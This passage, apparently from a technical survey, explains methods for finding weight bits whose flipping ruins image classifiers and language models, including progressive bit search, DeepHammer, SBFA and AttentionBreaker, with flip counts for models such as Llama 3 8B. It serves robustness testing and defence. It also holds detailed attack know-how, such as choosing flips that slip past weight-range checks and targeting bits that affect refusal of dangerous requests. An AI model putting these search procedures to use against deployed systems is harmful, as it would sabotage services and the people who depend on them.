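In a deep network, many layers separate the neuron from the answer, so DeepVigor finds these limits by searching:

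1. Add a large error to the neuron's output, run the network on a batch of inputs, and calculate the gradient of a measure that compares the top category's score with the others. Do this for an error of 10,000 and one of −10,000. Skip the neuron if the gradient is zero for more than 98% of the inputs.
2. For the remaining neurons, try errors of different sizes, up to 500,000 in either direction, to find the smallest ones that change the answer for each input.
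3. Combine the results into ranges of errors that never change the answer, always change it, or change it only for some inputs.
4. For each bit of the neuron's output, calculate the change that a flip would cause and look up the range it falls in. The share of vulnerable bits gives a score for the neuron or for the whole layer.

DeepVigor is only loosely a static method, because its search runs the network with altered values. But those values don't come from bit flips, and the resulting ranges apply to any error in a single neuron's output, including one caused by several flipped bits.

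Ahmadilivani and colleagues report that the ranges predict with 99.9% to 100% accuracy whether a bit flip will change the network's answer. They injected random single-bit flips into the neuron outputs of six small and medium-sized image classifiers, all using 32-bit floats, and ran the networks to check each prediction. They injected enough flips in each layer for a margin of error of one percentage point at 95% confidence. On test images not used to calculate the ranges, predictions of no change were right at least 99.95% of the time in every layer, and predictions of a change at least 99.91% of the time.

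These figures apply to errors that the ranges classify as clearly harmless or clearly harmful. The paper doesn't explain how errors that change the answer for only some inputs were counted, so the figures may leave out the hardest cases. Predictions are also judged only on whether the answer changed, so a fault that corrects a mistake by the healthy network still counts as harmful.

DeepVigor scores neurons, and its results don't transfer easily to weights because it assumes that only one neuron's output is wrong at a time. A faulty convolutional weight can corrupt a whole channel. The method is therefore better suited to faults in activations.

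### Cost in forward and backward passes

A forward pass runs the network on an input, and a backward pass calculates the gradients from the result.

| Score | Inputs | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value, DNL | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1P-DNL | one random input | 1 | 1 |
| First-order, including HASHTAG | real examples | 1 per example | 1 per example |
| Second-order, without interactions | real examples | 1 per example | about 2 per example |
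| DeepVigor | real examples | about 9 per neuron, each over the whole batch | 2 per neuron, each over the whole batch |

In Le Cun and colleagues' method, the second-order score needs an extra backward pass to calculate the curvatures, which takes about as much computation as calculating the gradients. Including the interactions takes far more. In Hassibi and Stork's method, the arithmetic for each example grows with the square of the number of weights.

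Gradient scores take much less computation than fault injection. Injecting 16,641 faults and running 1,000 images after each one takes more than 16 million forward passes. Computing a first-order score for every bit in the network takes 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes on the same images.

DeepVigor saves much less computation, needing an average of 9.1 forward passes per neuron compared with 32 for flipping every bit of a 32-bit output in turn. An 8-bit output has only eight bits to flip, so the saving could disappear in a quantised network unless the search also became shorter. For a network with 100,000 neurons, DeepVigor would have to run the whole set of images about 910,000 times, far more than a sampled injection campaign. That much computation is reasonable only for someone who needs a result for every neuron. To find a few dangerous weights, it makes more sense to score every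 weight with gradients and use the time saved to test bit flips in the best candidates.

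## Combining gradients with trial flips

To find every bit that is damaging on its own, a tester can flip each bit in turn and measure the loss of accuracy. Hong and colleagues did this for eight small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The smallest has 21,840 weights of 32 bits each, and testing all 698,880 flips on 10,000 images takes almost 7 billion forward passes. Large classifiers have thousands of times as many weights. A hybrid search avoids most of this work by using gradients to pick a few candidate bits and flipping only those.

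### Testing one flip at a time

For the other eleven networks in their study, Hong and colleagues still flipped one bit at a time but took three shortcuts:

- They tested each damaged copy on a tenth of the images, drawn at random from each category.
- They flipped only exponent bits, because the complete tests had shown that other bits rarely do serious damage. In the five largest networks, they flipped only the top exponent bit.
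- In those five networks, they tested 20,000 randomly chosen weights instead of all of them, then repeated the draw five times and averaged the results.

VGG16 has about 4.4 billion bits of weights in this format, and a complete test would flip each bit and run 50,000 images. The shortcuts reduce this to 100,000 flips with 5,000 images each, which is less than 1/400,000 of the work.

The shortcuts hardly changed the results. In the complete tests, every digit classifier except the one without ReLU had a damaging bit in 45% to 51% of its weights. With the shortcuts, the share was 40% to 49% in all eleven larger networks. Vulnerable weights are so common in float networks that testing only 20,000 weights is enough to measure a share near one half to within 0.7 percentage points.

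The image sampling looks wrong. The healthy VGG16 scored 79.52% on the full test set but 64.28% on the sample, and the other four large networks scored 4 to 7 points lower on their samples than on the full set. With 5,000 images, these gaps are too large to be due to chance. They probably have little effect on the results, because the team measured damage relative to the healthy network's accuracy.

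InceptionV3 had the lowest share of the five largest networks, at 40.8%. It contains extra classifiers that are used only during training, so flips in them are harmless afterwards. Leaving those weights out raised the share to 46.5%. A tester should remove unused weights before counting, because including them makes the network look safer than it is.

Developers often adapt a published network by keeping its early layers and retraining the rest for a new task. Hong and colleagues tested 1,000 weights from each layer of two such networks before and after adaptation. All the vulnerable weights in the unchanged layers were still vulnerable, and so were more than half of those in the retrained layers. Developers who adapt a published float model can therefore learn a good deal about the vulnerable weights in their own version from tests on the original.

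A bit flip can cause a specific error without greatly reducing overall accuracy. The same team looked for flips that changed the answer for one chosen image while reducing the network's accuracy by less than 5%. In a small digit classifier, a flip in any one of 141 weights could make the network classify a particular 4 as a 6. The exhaustive test described above and the searches below would not report these bits, because they are designed to find flips that cause a large loss of accuracy across many images.

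Testing every bit flip individually reveals much less about quantised networks. In an 8-bit version of the digit classifier LeNet5, the team found no single flip that reduced accuracy by a tenth. (The remaining 1% of vulnerable weights reported for quantised digit classifiers were in a version with one-bit weights.) Damage that large therefore takes at least two flips in the 8-bit version, which has about 500,000 bits. That makes about 125 billion pairs, too many to test.

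### Progressive bit search

Rakin and colleagues designed their search for this situation. It looks for the set of at most N flips that raises the loss most, and it builds the set one flip at a time. To choose candidates it needs a gradient for each bit, which follows from the formula for an 8-bit weight:

gradient for a bit = gradient for the weight × scale × value of the bit's place.

This is the first-order Taylor score applied to a single bit. For the weight of 0.5 used earlier, with a scale of 0.01 and a gradient of −0.2, the four highest bits score as follows:

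| Value of the place | Stored bit | Gradient for the bit | Predicted change in loss if it flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| −128 (sign bit) | 0 | +0.256 | +0.256 |
| 64 | 0 | −0.128 | −0.128 |
| 32 | 1 | −0.064 | +0.064 |
| 16 | 1 | −0.032 | +0.032 |

A flip should raise the loss if the bit is 0 and its gradient is positive, or if the bit is 1 and its gradient is negative. The sign bit always has the largest gradient in its weight, because it has the largest place value. For about half of all sign bits, however, a flip should lower the loss.

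The search then works like this:

1. Run the healthy network on a batch of images and save its answers. Rakin and colleagues used 128 images for small networks and 256 for large ones.
2. Calculate the gradient for every bit. The loss measures disagreement with the saved answers, so the images need no labels.
3. In one layer, find the bit with the largest gradient, ignoring its sign. Flip it if that should raise the loss.
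4. Run the damaged copy on the same images, record the loss, and restore the bit.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other layer.
6. Flip the bit that gave the highest loss and leave it flipped.
7. Return to step 2 with the damaged network. Stop when accuracy reaches the target or the number of flips reaches the limit.

The trial flips compensate for the gradient's poor predictions of the effects of large changes. The search chooses between layers using the measured loss, so it needs the gradient only to find one good candidate in each layer, but it selects that candidate using the gradient alone.

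Recalculating the gradients after each flip matters because the flips reinforce one another. *Bit-Flips Attack and Defense*, by the GitHub user elliothe, provides code for the search and part of a log from ResNet-18. In that log, the first flip lowered accuracy from 69.5% to 67.5%, and the second lowered it by almost 8 more percentage points. Gradients from the healthy network would not have shown how much the first flip changed the effect of the second.

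Rakin and colleagues ran the search five times on each of four classifiers for small photographs, using a new batch of images each time. They counted the flips needed to lower accuracy to below 11%, when random guessing would give 10%.

| Network, 8-bit weights | Flips needed in five runs |
|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 7, 10, 10, 12, 17 |
| ResNet-32 | 8, 9, 12, 13, 31 |
| ResNet-44 | 6, 10, 11, 13, 22 |
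| ResNet-56 | 16, 17, 18, 22, 22 |

The five runs in each row used the same network, so these differences come from the images. One run on ResNet-32 needed almost four times as many flips as another, which makes a single run a poor basis for comparing networks.

### DeepHammer

Progressive bit search assumes that any bit can flip, but in real memory only some can, and each usually flips in one direction. *DeepHammer* adds these limits to the search by using a list of the bits that can flip in a particular memory module, along with their directions. It changes the search loop in three ways.

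The search tests several candidate bits per layer, so it can use measured damage to choose between bits in the same layer as well as between layers. It tests candidates even when the gradient predicts an improvement. It then ranks them by the accuracy that remains after each trial flip and goes down the ranking until it reaches a bit that can be flipped in memory. The weights are stored in 4-kilobyte blocks, and the search allows only one flip per block.

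The team applied it to twelve combinations of network and task, all with 8-bit weights:

| Task | Network | Weights (millions) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Accuracy from guessing (%) | Fewest flips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, 10 categories | LeNet | 0.65 | 90.20 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 3 |
| Spoken commands, 12 categories | VGG-11 | 132 | 96.36 | 3.43 | 8.33 | 5 |
| | VGG-13 | 133 | 96.38 | 3.25 | 8.33 | 7 |
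| Small photographs, 10 categories | ResNet-20 | 0.27 | 90.70 | 10.92 | 10.00 | 21 |
| | AlexNet | 61 | 84.40 | 10.46 | 10.00 | 5 |
| | VGG-11 | 132 | 89.40 | 10.27 | 10.00 | 3 |
| | VGG-16 | 138 | 93.24 | 10.82 | 10.00 | 13 |
| Photographs, 1,000 categories | SqueezeNet | 1.2 | 57.00 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 18 |
| | MobileNet-V2 | 2.1 | 72.01 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 2 |
| | ResNet-18 | 11 | 69.52 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 24 |
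| | ResNet-34 | 21 | 72.78 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 23 |
| | ResNet-50 | 23 | 75.56 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 23 |

The team also produced the flips on real memory.

In these results, a network's size is a poor predictor of how many flips it takes to ruin it. ResNet-20, the smallest network, took 21 flips, while VGG-11, with almost 500 times as many weights, took three on the same task. All four ResNets took more than 20. The team suggests that their residual connections, which carry activations past some layers unchanged, may make them more resilient. This advantage is much less certain because Rakin and colleagues ruined ResNet-18 with 13 flips and ResNet-50 with 11, which is fewer than, or about the same as, VGG-16 took here on an easier task.

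A ruined network gives nearly every input the same answer, and which answer depends on the images used to calculate the gradients. This probably explains why the speech networks scored below chance, since their one answer may have been a rare command. When the team calculated ResNet-20's gradients from images in only one category, 18 flips made the network put 99.63% of all test images in that category. A tester who wants a general ranking should therefore use images from every category and repeat the search with several batches.

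The chosen bits were mostly in the first and last few layers. The team attributes this to early errors growing as they pass through the network and late errors changing the output directly. The pattern varies between networks. According to the paper's summary, most flips in networks without residual connections were in early layers, yet all three flips in VGG-11 on small photographs were near the end.

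In VGG-16, more than 70% of the chosen flips changed a 1 to a 0, whereas all the damaging flips that Hong and colleagues counted in float networks changed a 0 to a 1. The difference comes from the number format. Changing the sign bit of an 8-bit integer from 1 to 0 adds 128 steps, which can turn a small negative weight into the largest positive weight in its layer.

The damage depends on the combination of bits flipped. Flipping extra bits along with the chosen ones made the attack weaker, presumably because some of the errors cancelled out. The tenth flip was the best choice only after the first nine, so the list doesn't rank the bits by how much damage each does alone.

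To test how much the results depend on the memory, the team started with a list of about 600,000 flippable bits in one module and randomly removed most of them. With 0.1% of the list left, the search still reduced the accuracy of AlexNet and VGG-11 to about chance but failed on VGG-16. ResNet-20 still had 15.75% accuracy after the search with 1% of the list left, and the search failed on it at 0.1%. With one byte per weight, ResNet-20 fills only about 66 blocks of memory, compared with almost 34,000 for VGG-16, so there are few places where a useful bit can also be flippable.

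A restricted search is suitable for assessing one machine. Another memory module can flip different bits, so someone protecting a model that will run on many machines should search without the restriction. On the original module, the restriction made little difference for ResNet-20, where the search needed 21 flips with it and 20 without it.

### The cost of a search

If a tester tries ten candidates in each of ResNet-50's 54 layers, each step takes 540 trial runs and one backward pass. Trying every bit of the network's 23 million 8-bit weights would take 184 million trial runs, about 340,000 times as many.

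The search's advantage over trying every combination of bits grows with the number of flips. Trying every pair would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ trial runs, and trying every set of 23 would take more than 10¹⁶⁷. The search finds 23 flips in 23 × 540, or 12,420, runs. With 128 images per run, that is about 1.6 million forward passes, a tenth of what 16,641 random injections with 1,000 images each would take.

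Elliothe reports that choosing one bit in ResNet-18 takes about two seconds with 128 images. Each full round took about a minute, presumably because the code also measured accuracy on the whole test set. Measuring accuracy only every few flips would save most of that time. The *DeepHammer* search took about 120 seconds per candidate, though it is unclear whether a candidate is one bit or a complete set. Even if it is one bit, finding 24 bits would take about 48 minutes.

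Batches can also be very small. Elliothe used ten images for MobileNet-V2, because more would have exceeded the GPU's memory. The search found a single flip that lowered accuracy on the full test set from 71.1% to about 0.2%.

### Why the answer is an upper bound

If a search ruins a network with 13 flips, then 13 are enough. The smallest number that would be enough may be lower, because the search is greedy: it takes the best next step each time and never considers whether a worse first step would lead to a better set. In this invented example, a loss of about 7 means that the network is guessing:

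| Bits flipped | Loss |
|---|---|
| none | 1.0 |
| A | 1.5 |
| B | 1.1 |
| C | 1.1 |
| A and B | 1.7 |
| A and C | 1.7 |
| B and C | 7.0 |
| A, B and C | 7.2 |

The greedy search flips A first, because A does the most damage alone. It then adds B or C and reaches a loss of only 1.7, so it needs a third flip to ruin the network, even though flipping just B and C would have been enough.

Several published results suggest that searches miss smaller sets of flips. MobileNet-V2 needed two flips in *DeepHammer* but only one in Elliothe's run, either because the memory could not flip that bit or because the search missed it. *DeepHammer* lists three different sets for VGG-16, with 13, 18 and 20 flips. In one run on a 4-bit version of ResNet-56, Rakin and colleagues counted 23 flips but only 21 changed bits at the end, so the search flipped one bit and later flipped it back.

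A network also has many more damaging sets of bits than one search finds. *DeepHammer* ran an unrestricted search on VGG-16, then repeatedly treated the bits it had found as protected and searched among the rest. After ten rounds, the search was still about as effective as at the start. Protecting only the bits from one search therefore achieves very little.

A failed search is even harder to interpret. The gradient may have left the damaging bits off the list of candidates, which can happen when a unit is inactive for every image in the batch. The damage may need two flips that are each harmless alone, or the tester may have stopped too early. *DeepHammer* doubled the width of ResNet-20 and found that 30 flips left it with an accuracy of 14.19%, whereas 21 flips had reduced the original to 10.92%. The wider network may be more robust, but the same network can need 8 flips in one run and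 31 in another, so one search on each network is weak evidence of a difference.

A failed search is more informative if the tester uses new batches of images, tests more candidates per layer, and allows more flips. *Attacking Graph Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2023) describes a version of progressive bit search that tries combinations of two or more bits when no single flip raises the loss. In the invented example, this version would find the pair B and C if A were absent and B and C each left the loss at 1.0. Testing pairs takes much more computing time, since 540 candidates form 145,530 pairs. Whatever the settings, a successful search should be reported as "at most 13 flips" and a failed one as "no damaging set found in 20 runs of up to 50 flips", not as "safe up to 50 flips".

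Proving that a network is safe requires a different method. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) presents BFAVerifier, a tool that either proves no bit-flip attack of a specified kind exists or identifies every vulnerable parameter. It first treats the parameters that might change as unknowns and calculates a range that contains every output they could produce. If no output in that range violates the network's required behaviour, the proof is complete. The range may be wider than necessary, so failing this check does not mean an attack exists. If the check fails, the tool converts the problem into an equivalent mixed-integer linear programme, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, and passes it to a standard solver. Such exact methods usually become very slow as networks grow, so a greedy search is often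 the only practical option for large models.

### Why random errors look so harmless

*DeepHammer* reports the same contrast in an 8-bit ResNet-20 that Rakin and colleagues found in ResNet-18. Flipping 100 random bits lowered the ResNet-20's accuracy by less than 1%.

ResNet-20's weights take up about 2.16 million bits. A random draw of 100 of them has about one chance in 10⁹² of including all 21 that the search chose. Many other sets of 21 would do as much damage, but even if there were 10⁹⁰ such sets, a random draw of 100 bits would contain a complete one at most about once in 100 tries.

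One flip can be enough to ruin MobileNet-V2, but at a bit error rate of one in a million, that particular bit flips in only one run out of a million. The network has about 17 million bits, so an average run would have around 17 flips, and they would nearly always miss the damaging bit. That bit would therefore lower the average accuracy by less than 0.0001 percentage points, far too little to show up on a curve like those that Reagen's team drew.

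For float networks, the two kinds of test give much closer results. If each random flip has a 1.3% chance of serious damage, as Hong and colleagues estimated for VGG16, then 100 separate trials have about a 73% chance of finding at least one damaging bit. Random testing is therefore enough to show that such a network is fragile, but a search is still useful for finding the worst bits. *Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models* (2024) presents a search that aims to do the most damage with the fewest flips.

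## Searching models with billions of parameters

A language model with 8 billion 16-bit weights stores 128 billion bits. At one second per trial, one machine would take about 4,000 years to flip each bit in turn. A thousand machines would still need about four years, and they would test only single flips.

The earlier methods run into different limits at this size. The table shows them applied to Llama 3 8B, assuming each run takes one second. Llama 3 8B is an open language model with 8 billion weights, most of them in 224 large matrices.

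| Method | Work for Llama 3 8B | What fails first |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping every bit | 128 billion runs, 4,000 years | time |
| Random faults in the whole model | 16,641 runs, under five hours | coverage of rare bits |
| Random faults in each matrix | 3.7 million runs, 43 days | time, then coverage |
| DeepVigor's ranges | 12.5 million runs for one token, 145 days | time |
| Absolute value of each weight | one pass through the stored weights | accuracy of the score |
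| Gradient scores, progressive bit search | one gradient for every weight | memory |
| Second-order scores with interactions | a table of 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries | storage |

A gradient is one more number per weight, so if the weights are 16-bit, 16-bit gradients take as much memory as the weights and 32-bit gradients take twice as much. The backward pass also needs the activations from the forward pass. For Llama 3 8B, with 16 texts of 1,024 tokens in each batch, Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Ghosting Your LLM* that the weights take 16 GB, the gradients 32 GB and the activations 20 GB, for a total of 68 GB. Processing one text at a time would reduce the activations to just over 1 GB, and also using 16-bit gradients would reduce the total to about 33 GB.

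Progressive bit search recalculates gradients after every flip, which needs no more memory than calculating them once. Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *AttentionBreaker*, argue instead that this recalculation exhausts the memory as models grow. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, calculated gradients for a model with 14.8 billion weights in 67 seconds on one GPU with 80 GB of memory. At 16 bits each, the model's weights and gradients together take about 59 GB. That GPU would run out of memory at about 20 billion weights, unless the tester kept only some of the gradients at a time.

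### SBFA: gradients and a limit on the change

SBFA stands for Sneaky Bit-Flip Attack. It gives each weight the score

|gradient| × largest allowed change from one bit flip,

where a change is allowed if the new value lies between the smallest and largest weights already in that layer. Suppose an FP16 weight of 0.5 has a gradient of −0.2, and its layer's weights run from −1 to 1. Flipping the top exponent bit would give 32,768, so the method excludes that flip. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, a change of 1, which is the largest allowed. The score is therefore 0.2.

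Guo and colleagues set this limit because extreme values are easy to detect and often produce an invalid number that stops the program. When they ran progressive bit search without the limit on a 32-bit version of Qwen-1.8B, a numerical error ended the search at the fourth flip, with accuracy still at 73%. With the limit, 13 flips lowered accuracy to 1%.

The limit excludes the exponent flips that do the most damage in a floating-point model, so SBFA's list is a poor guide to random faults, which can hit any bit. The list is more useful to someone who already checks that weights stay within their normal range, because it contains only flips that this check would miss.

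The program can find the 100 highest-scoring weights without scoring every weight. It sorts each layer's weights by the size of their gradients, largest first, and keeps a list of the 100 highest scores found so far. No allowed change to a weight can exceed the layer's whole range, so the size of the gradient times that range is an upper bound on the score. If the range is 2 and the hundredth score is 0.3, the program can skip the rest of the layer once the gradients fall below 0.15. In Qwen3-14B, this reduced the number of scores from 14.8 billion to 15,569 without losing any candidate that belonged in the top 100. The main use of memory remains, because the program still needs every gradient before it can sort them.

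The program then flips each of the 100 candidates on its own and measures accuracy on 100 questions. If no single flip does enough damage, it keeps the most damaging one and starts again with new gradients. The score ignores the gradient's sign, so some candidates are flips that should help the model, according to the gradient, and the trials have to rule these out.

Guo and colleagues tested seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and SST-2, which asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. They report the best of three runs. With bfloat16 weights, flipping one bit reduced every model's accuracy to zero on both tests. Guessing would score about 25% on MMLU and 50% on SST-2, so the damaged models had presumably stopped giving usable answers.

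Quantisation gave the models only limited protection. The conversion to 8 bits left some small components, such as biases and normalisation weights, in floating point. When the search could flip bits only in the 8-bit weights, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 combinations of model and test, and the other three took between three and seven. When it could also flip bits in the floating-point components, one flip was enough in all 14. For Gemma3-12B on MMLU, the search found no single flip that was enough among the 8-bit weights, but it found 22 when it included the floating-point components. A search of a quantised model should therefore include the unquantised parts.

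In Llama 3.1 8B, the search found two 8-bit flips that could each ruin the model's MMLU score. If such bits are that rare, random injection would almost certainly miss them.

The search took 18 minutes for Qwen3-14B on one NVIDIA A100 GPU and 12 minutes for Qwen3-1.7B. It makes 100 trial flips regardless of model size, and these took about three quarters of the time. Each trial on the larger model took about eight seconds, so the one second per trial assumed in the first estimate was too low.

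On an 8-bit Llama 3 8B, progressive bit search needed three bit flips to bring MMLU accuracy to zero, while SBFA needed one. A likely reason is that progressive bit search, as Rakin's team designed it, tries one candidate per layer, whereas SBFA's 100 candidates can all come from the same layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, many of the damaging bits were in a single matrix. When Guo and colleagues excluded that matrix, they still found 18 bits elsewhere that each reduced accuracy to nearly zero when flipped alone.

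### AttentionBreaker: from layers to a few weights

AttentionBreaker calculates the gradients once, then narrows the search in three steps:

1. Score each weight by a blend of its absolute value and the size of its gradient. In each layer, flip the top bit of a small percentage of the highest-scoring weights, record the loss, and restore them. Keep the five layers with the highest loss.
2. In each of these layers, vary the percentage to find the smallest one that raises the loss above a chosen threshold. Keep the layer that needs the fewest flips.
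3. Reduce this set of flips with an evolutionary search. Make several copies of the set and delete random members from each. Score every copy by its loss divided by its number of flips, and give it a negative score if the loss is below the threshold. Keep the best copy, combine it with others, delete more members, and repeat.

In an 8-bit Llama 3 8B, the first step reduced the search from 8 billion weights to 210 million, the second to 5,872 and the third to three. The search strongly favours small sets because it divides the loss by the number of flips. At a loss of 8, a set of 5,872 flips would score 0.0014 and a set of three would score 2.7. Das and colleagues report that the three flips reduced MMLU accuracy from 67.3% to zero.

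| Model | Weights (billions) | Flips needed, 8-bit | Flips needed, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8.03 | 3 | 28 |
| LLaVA 1.6, which also accepts images | 7.57 | 15 | 53 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.82 | 4 | 9 |

BitNet-large has only 729 million weights but took 45,811 bit flips. Each weight is −1, 0 or 1, so a single flip can't change a weight very much. The experiments used four A100 GPUs with 80 GB each.

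The three steps save time by ruling out most combinations. All the flips come from one layer, and the third step can't restore a weight that the second step excluded. The first step also favours large layers, because the same percentage means more flips in a layer with more weights. A small layer with one critical weight could rank below a large layer with thousands of moderately sensitive ones.

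For the 8-bit Llama 3 8B, the search did not need gradients. It chose the same three weights and bits when the team scored weights by absolute value alone.

### Activation outliers instead of gradients

Almalky and colleagues leave out gradients from the start. They use a known property of language models, that a few activations are far larger than the rest. These activations are called outliers. The method first measures the standard deviation of the activations entering and leaving each layer, and chooses the layer where it changes most. Within that layer, each weight's score is

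|weight| × √(sum of the squares of the inputs it multiplies).

Suppose one weight is 0.5 and the root of its input's summed squares is 2, while another weight is 0.1 and the root for its input is 300. Multiplying each weight by its root gives scores of 1 and 30. The smaller weight ranks higher because it multiplies an outlier input.

The program then flips the top bit of each of the highest-scoring weights in turn and keeps the most damaging flip. This is a hybrid search as defined earlier, although it never runs a backward pass. The program needs text to produce the activations, but any public text will do. The paper describes an attacker who knows only the model's architecture, but the program also needs a copy of the weights because the score includes their values.

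Almalky and colleagues tested models with 7 to 13 billion weights. They needed one bit flip to ruin the 4-bit version of Llama 2 7B, three for DeepSeek 7B, 12 for Llama 2 13B and 24 for Mistral 7B. The 8-bit versions needed at most 16 flips. For Llama 3 8B, they estimate that their search needs about 34 GB of memory, half as much as a gradient search with the same batch.

This method relies heavily on its choice of layer. A layer that changes the spread of the activations isn't necessarily the most fragile, and a disastrous bit flip can occur in a layer that leaves the spread unchanged. SBFA avoids this problem by searching the whole model for candidates.

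### Weights the model can't do without

The three weights that AttentionBreaker found in Llama 3 8B appear to be replaceable. After the bit flips, retraining the damaged model on an arithmetic task left its accuracy at zero. When the team set the three weights to zero before retraining, accuracy recovered to 79.1%, compared with 85.2% before the attack. The wrong values therefore caused most of the harm, and losing the original ones caused little.

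For some other weights, removing just one raises a model's perplexity by orders of magnitude. Yu and colleagues called these super weights. To find them, a tester runs a text through the undamaged model, looks for an extreme spike in the activations, and traces it back to the weight that produced it. This takes one forward pass and no trial flips.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed the super weights that Yu's team published for five models, and perplexity rose sharply in all of them. In OLMo-7B, it rose from 9.59 to 42,024. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, so a tester who measured only accuracy would have missed most of the damage.

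Some bit flips nearly zero a weight. Flipping the second-highest exponent bit of 0.5 in bfloat16 from 1 to 0 leaves about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. Hong's team found that flips from 1 to 0 did no serious damage in image classifiers, but one that nearly zeroed a super weight would presumably be as harmful as zeroing it. A sign flip changes a weight by twice as much as zeroing does, so it might do even more damage. Subramanian and colleagues tested neither kind of flip.

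They also zeroed weights in five other models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, choosing the weights by absolute value. This had no measurable effect. They conclude that super weights aren't equally important in every language model. But they didn't trace activation spikes in these five, so the models may have super weights that the search by absolute value missed.

This failure doesn't necessarily contradict AttentionBreaker, which used size to find its three weights. AttentionBreaker used size only to pick candidates, then tested them with trial flips, and it gave the weights large wrong values. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the largest weights without trying alternatives. Size can therefore help narrow a search even if the largest weights aren't the ones the model depends on.

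### Sensitivity entropy

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, score a bit by how much flipping it changes the model's probabilities for the next token. If the healthy model gives a token the probability p and the faulted model gives it q, the score is

sensitivity entropy = average over prompts of Σ q × ln(q / p),

where Σ means adding up the results for all possible tokens. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and a flip changes their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5. For that prompt, the score is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. It is zero if nothing changes. Unlike accuracy, it registers a fault that makes the model less certain without changing its answer.

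The search keeps the top 0.01% of bits by this score, then uses gradients and trial prompts to reduce them to about 1,000. A final ranking selects five bits for each of three kinds of failure: factual errors, weaker reasoning and harmful answers.

The first step is hard to carry out because scoring a bit requires running a copy of the model with that bit faulted, and the formula samples prompts but not bits. A model with 1.5 billion 16-bit weights has 24 billion bits, so scoring them all would take at least 24 billion runs. It is unclear from the paper's description how the team avoided this.

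The results are also difficult to interpret. Yan and colleagues report that flipping the bits chosen to cause harmful answers reduced average accuracy to 5.2%, compared with 57.3% for randomly chosen bits. They attribute the damage to single flips, but they describe the experiment in units of 500 flips. They also attribute a result to the output layer that their table lists for the feedforward layers, which process each token separately. The score is useful for comparing a short list of candidates, but the evidence for the full search is weak.

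### Does size make a model safer?

Yan and colleagues conclude that larger models withstand bit flips better, and they attribute this to spare parameters. They tested models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, and 5,000 flips left the smallest with 4.8% accuracy and the largest with 58.4%. But the same number of flips affects a much larger share of a small model's bits. If both models stored their weights in the same format, the bit error rate was about 47 times as high in the smallest as in the largest.

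Two of the reported results allow a comparison at equal rates:

| Model size | Flips | Flips per billion weights | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 5,000 | 714 | 15.3% |
| 7 billion | 500 | 71 | 40.7% |
| 70 billion | 5,000 | 71 | 58.4% |

At equal rates, the gap between the two models shrinks from 43 percentage points to 18. Some of the remaining gap may exist because the larger model was more accurate to begin with.

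AttentionBreaker's comparison with random flips suggests even less benefit from size. It took about 450 million random flips to ruin the 8-bit Phi-3-mini and 960 million to ruin the 8-bit Llama 3 8B. Both are about 1.5% of the model's bits, although AttentionBreaker may have increased the rate in steps too coarse to show a small difference. The paper's text gives a rate nearer 0.1% for Llama, so the comparison between the models is more reliable than the rate. At the same bit error rate, a larger model also receives more flips, so extra weights give no protection if they only dilute a fixed number of flips.

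Model size made no clear difference to the damage from chosen flips in the range that Guo and colleagues tested. Of SBFA's 100 candidate flips for each model on MMLU, 53 could each ruin Qwen3-1.7B alone, compared with 15 for Qwen3-4B, 38 for Qwen3-8B and 40 for Qwen3-14B, all in bfloat16. These counts can't exceed 100, so they don't measure how many such bits each model contains, but they show that one flip can ruin a model with 14 billion weights.

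### Do the locations depend on the data?

If harmful locations hardly depend on the data, a tester can search once with public text and use the result for every application of the model. The best evidence for this concerns outliers. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 passages through OLMo-1B and recorded which weights produced the largest activation spikes. Only 58 weights appeared across all the passages, and nine of them appeared every time. The list settled after about 100 passages, and the whole test took minutes on one GPU.

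Almalky and colleagues repeated their search with four public datasets and found nearly the same weights each time. The search for Llama 2 13B sometimes found additional weights, but the first two were always the same. This stability may come partly from the method, which looks for activation outliers, because these tend to stay in the same places whatever the text. The datasets are also similar, since they all contain encyclopaedia articles or English multiple-choice questions. The search was not tested with computer code or other languages.

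Researchers have also tested whether bit flips chosen with one task damage a model's performance on others. Guo and colleagues chose flips with MMLU and then tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on other tasks. Accuracy fell to zero on SST-2 and on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and to 32% and 41% on ARC-Easy. These results don't show that a search with those tasks would have chosen the same bits, because a model that can no longer produce coherent text will fail almost any test.

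Gradient searches seem to depend more on the data. In the 8-bit Llama 3 8B, SBFA searched with MMLU and found 39 bit flips that could each ruin the model alone, but it found only three with SST-2. The data may not explain the whole gap, because a flip had to lower accuracy below 25% on MMLU but only below 50% on SST-2. But Rakin's tests on image classifiers showed a similar dependence when only the batch of images changed.

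Almalky and colleagues also claim that the same locations remain critical after fine-tuning (further training for a particular task), but they tested the same flips on different benchmarks, not on a retrained model. AttentionBreaker provides some direct evidence. Das's team trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on the healthy Llama 3 8B, and accuracy stayed at zero when they loaded it into the damaged model. An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, so this doesn't show what happens when fine-tuning changes all of them.

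A single search with public text is a reasonable way to find bits that make the whole model fail. To find bits that affect only one skill, or only whether the model refuses dangerous requests, the tester needs prompts that exercise that behaviour.

### The largest models tested

| Method | Largest model | Result for that model |
|---|---|---|
| SBFA | Qwen3-14B | one flip, in bfloat16 or 8-bit weights |
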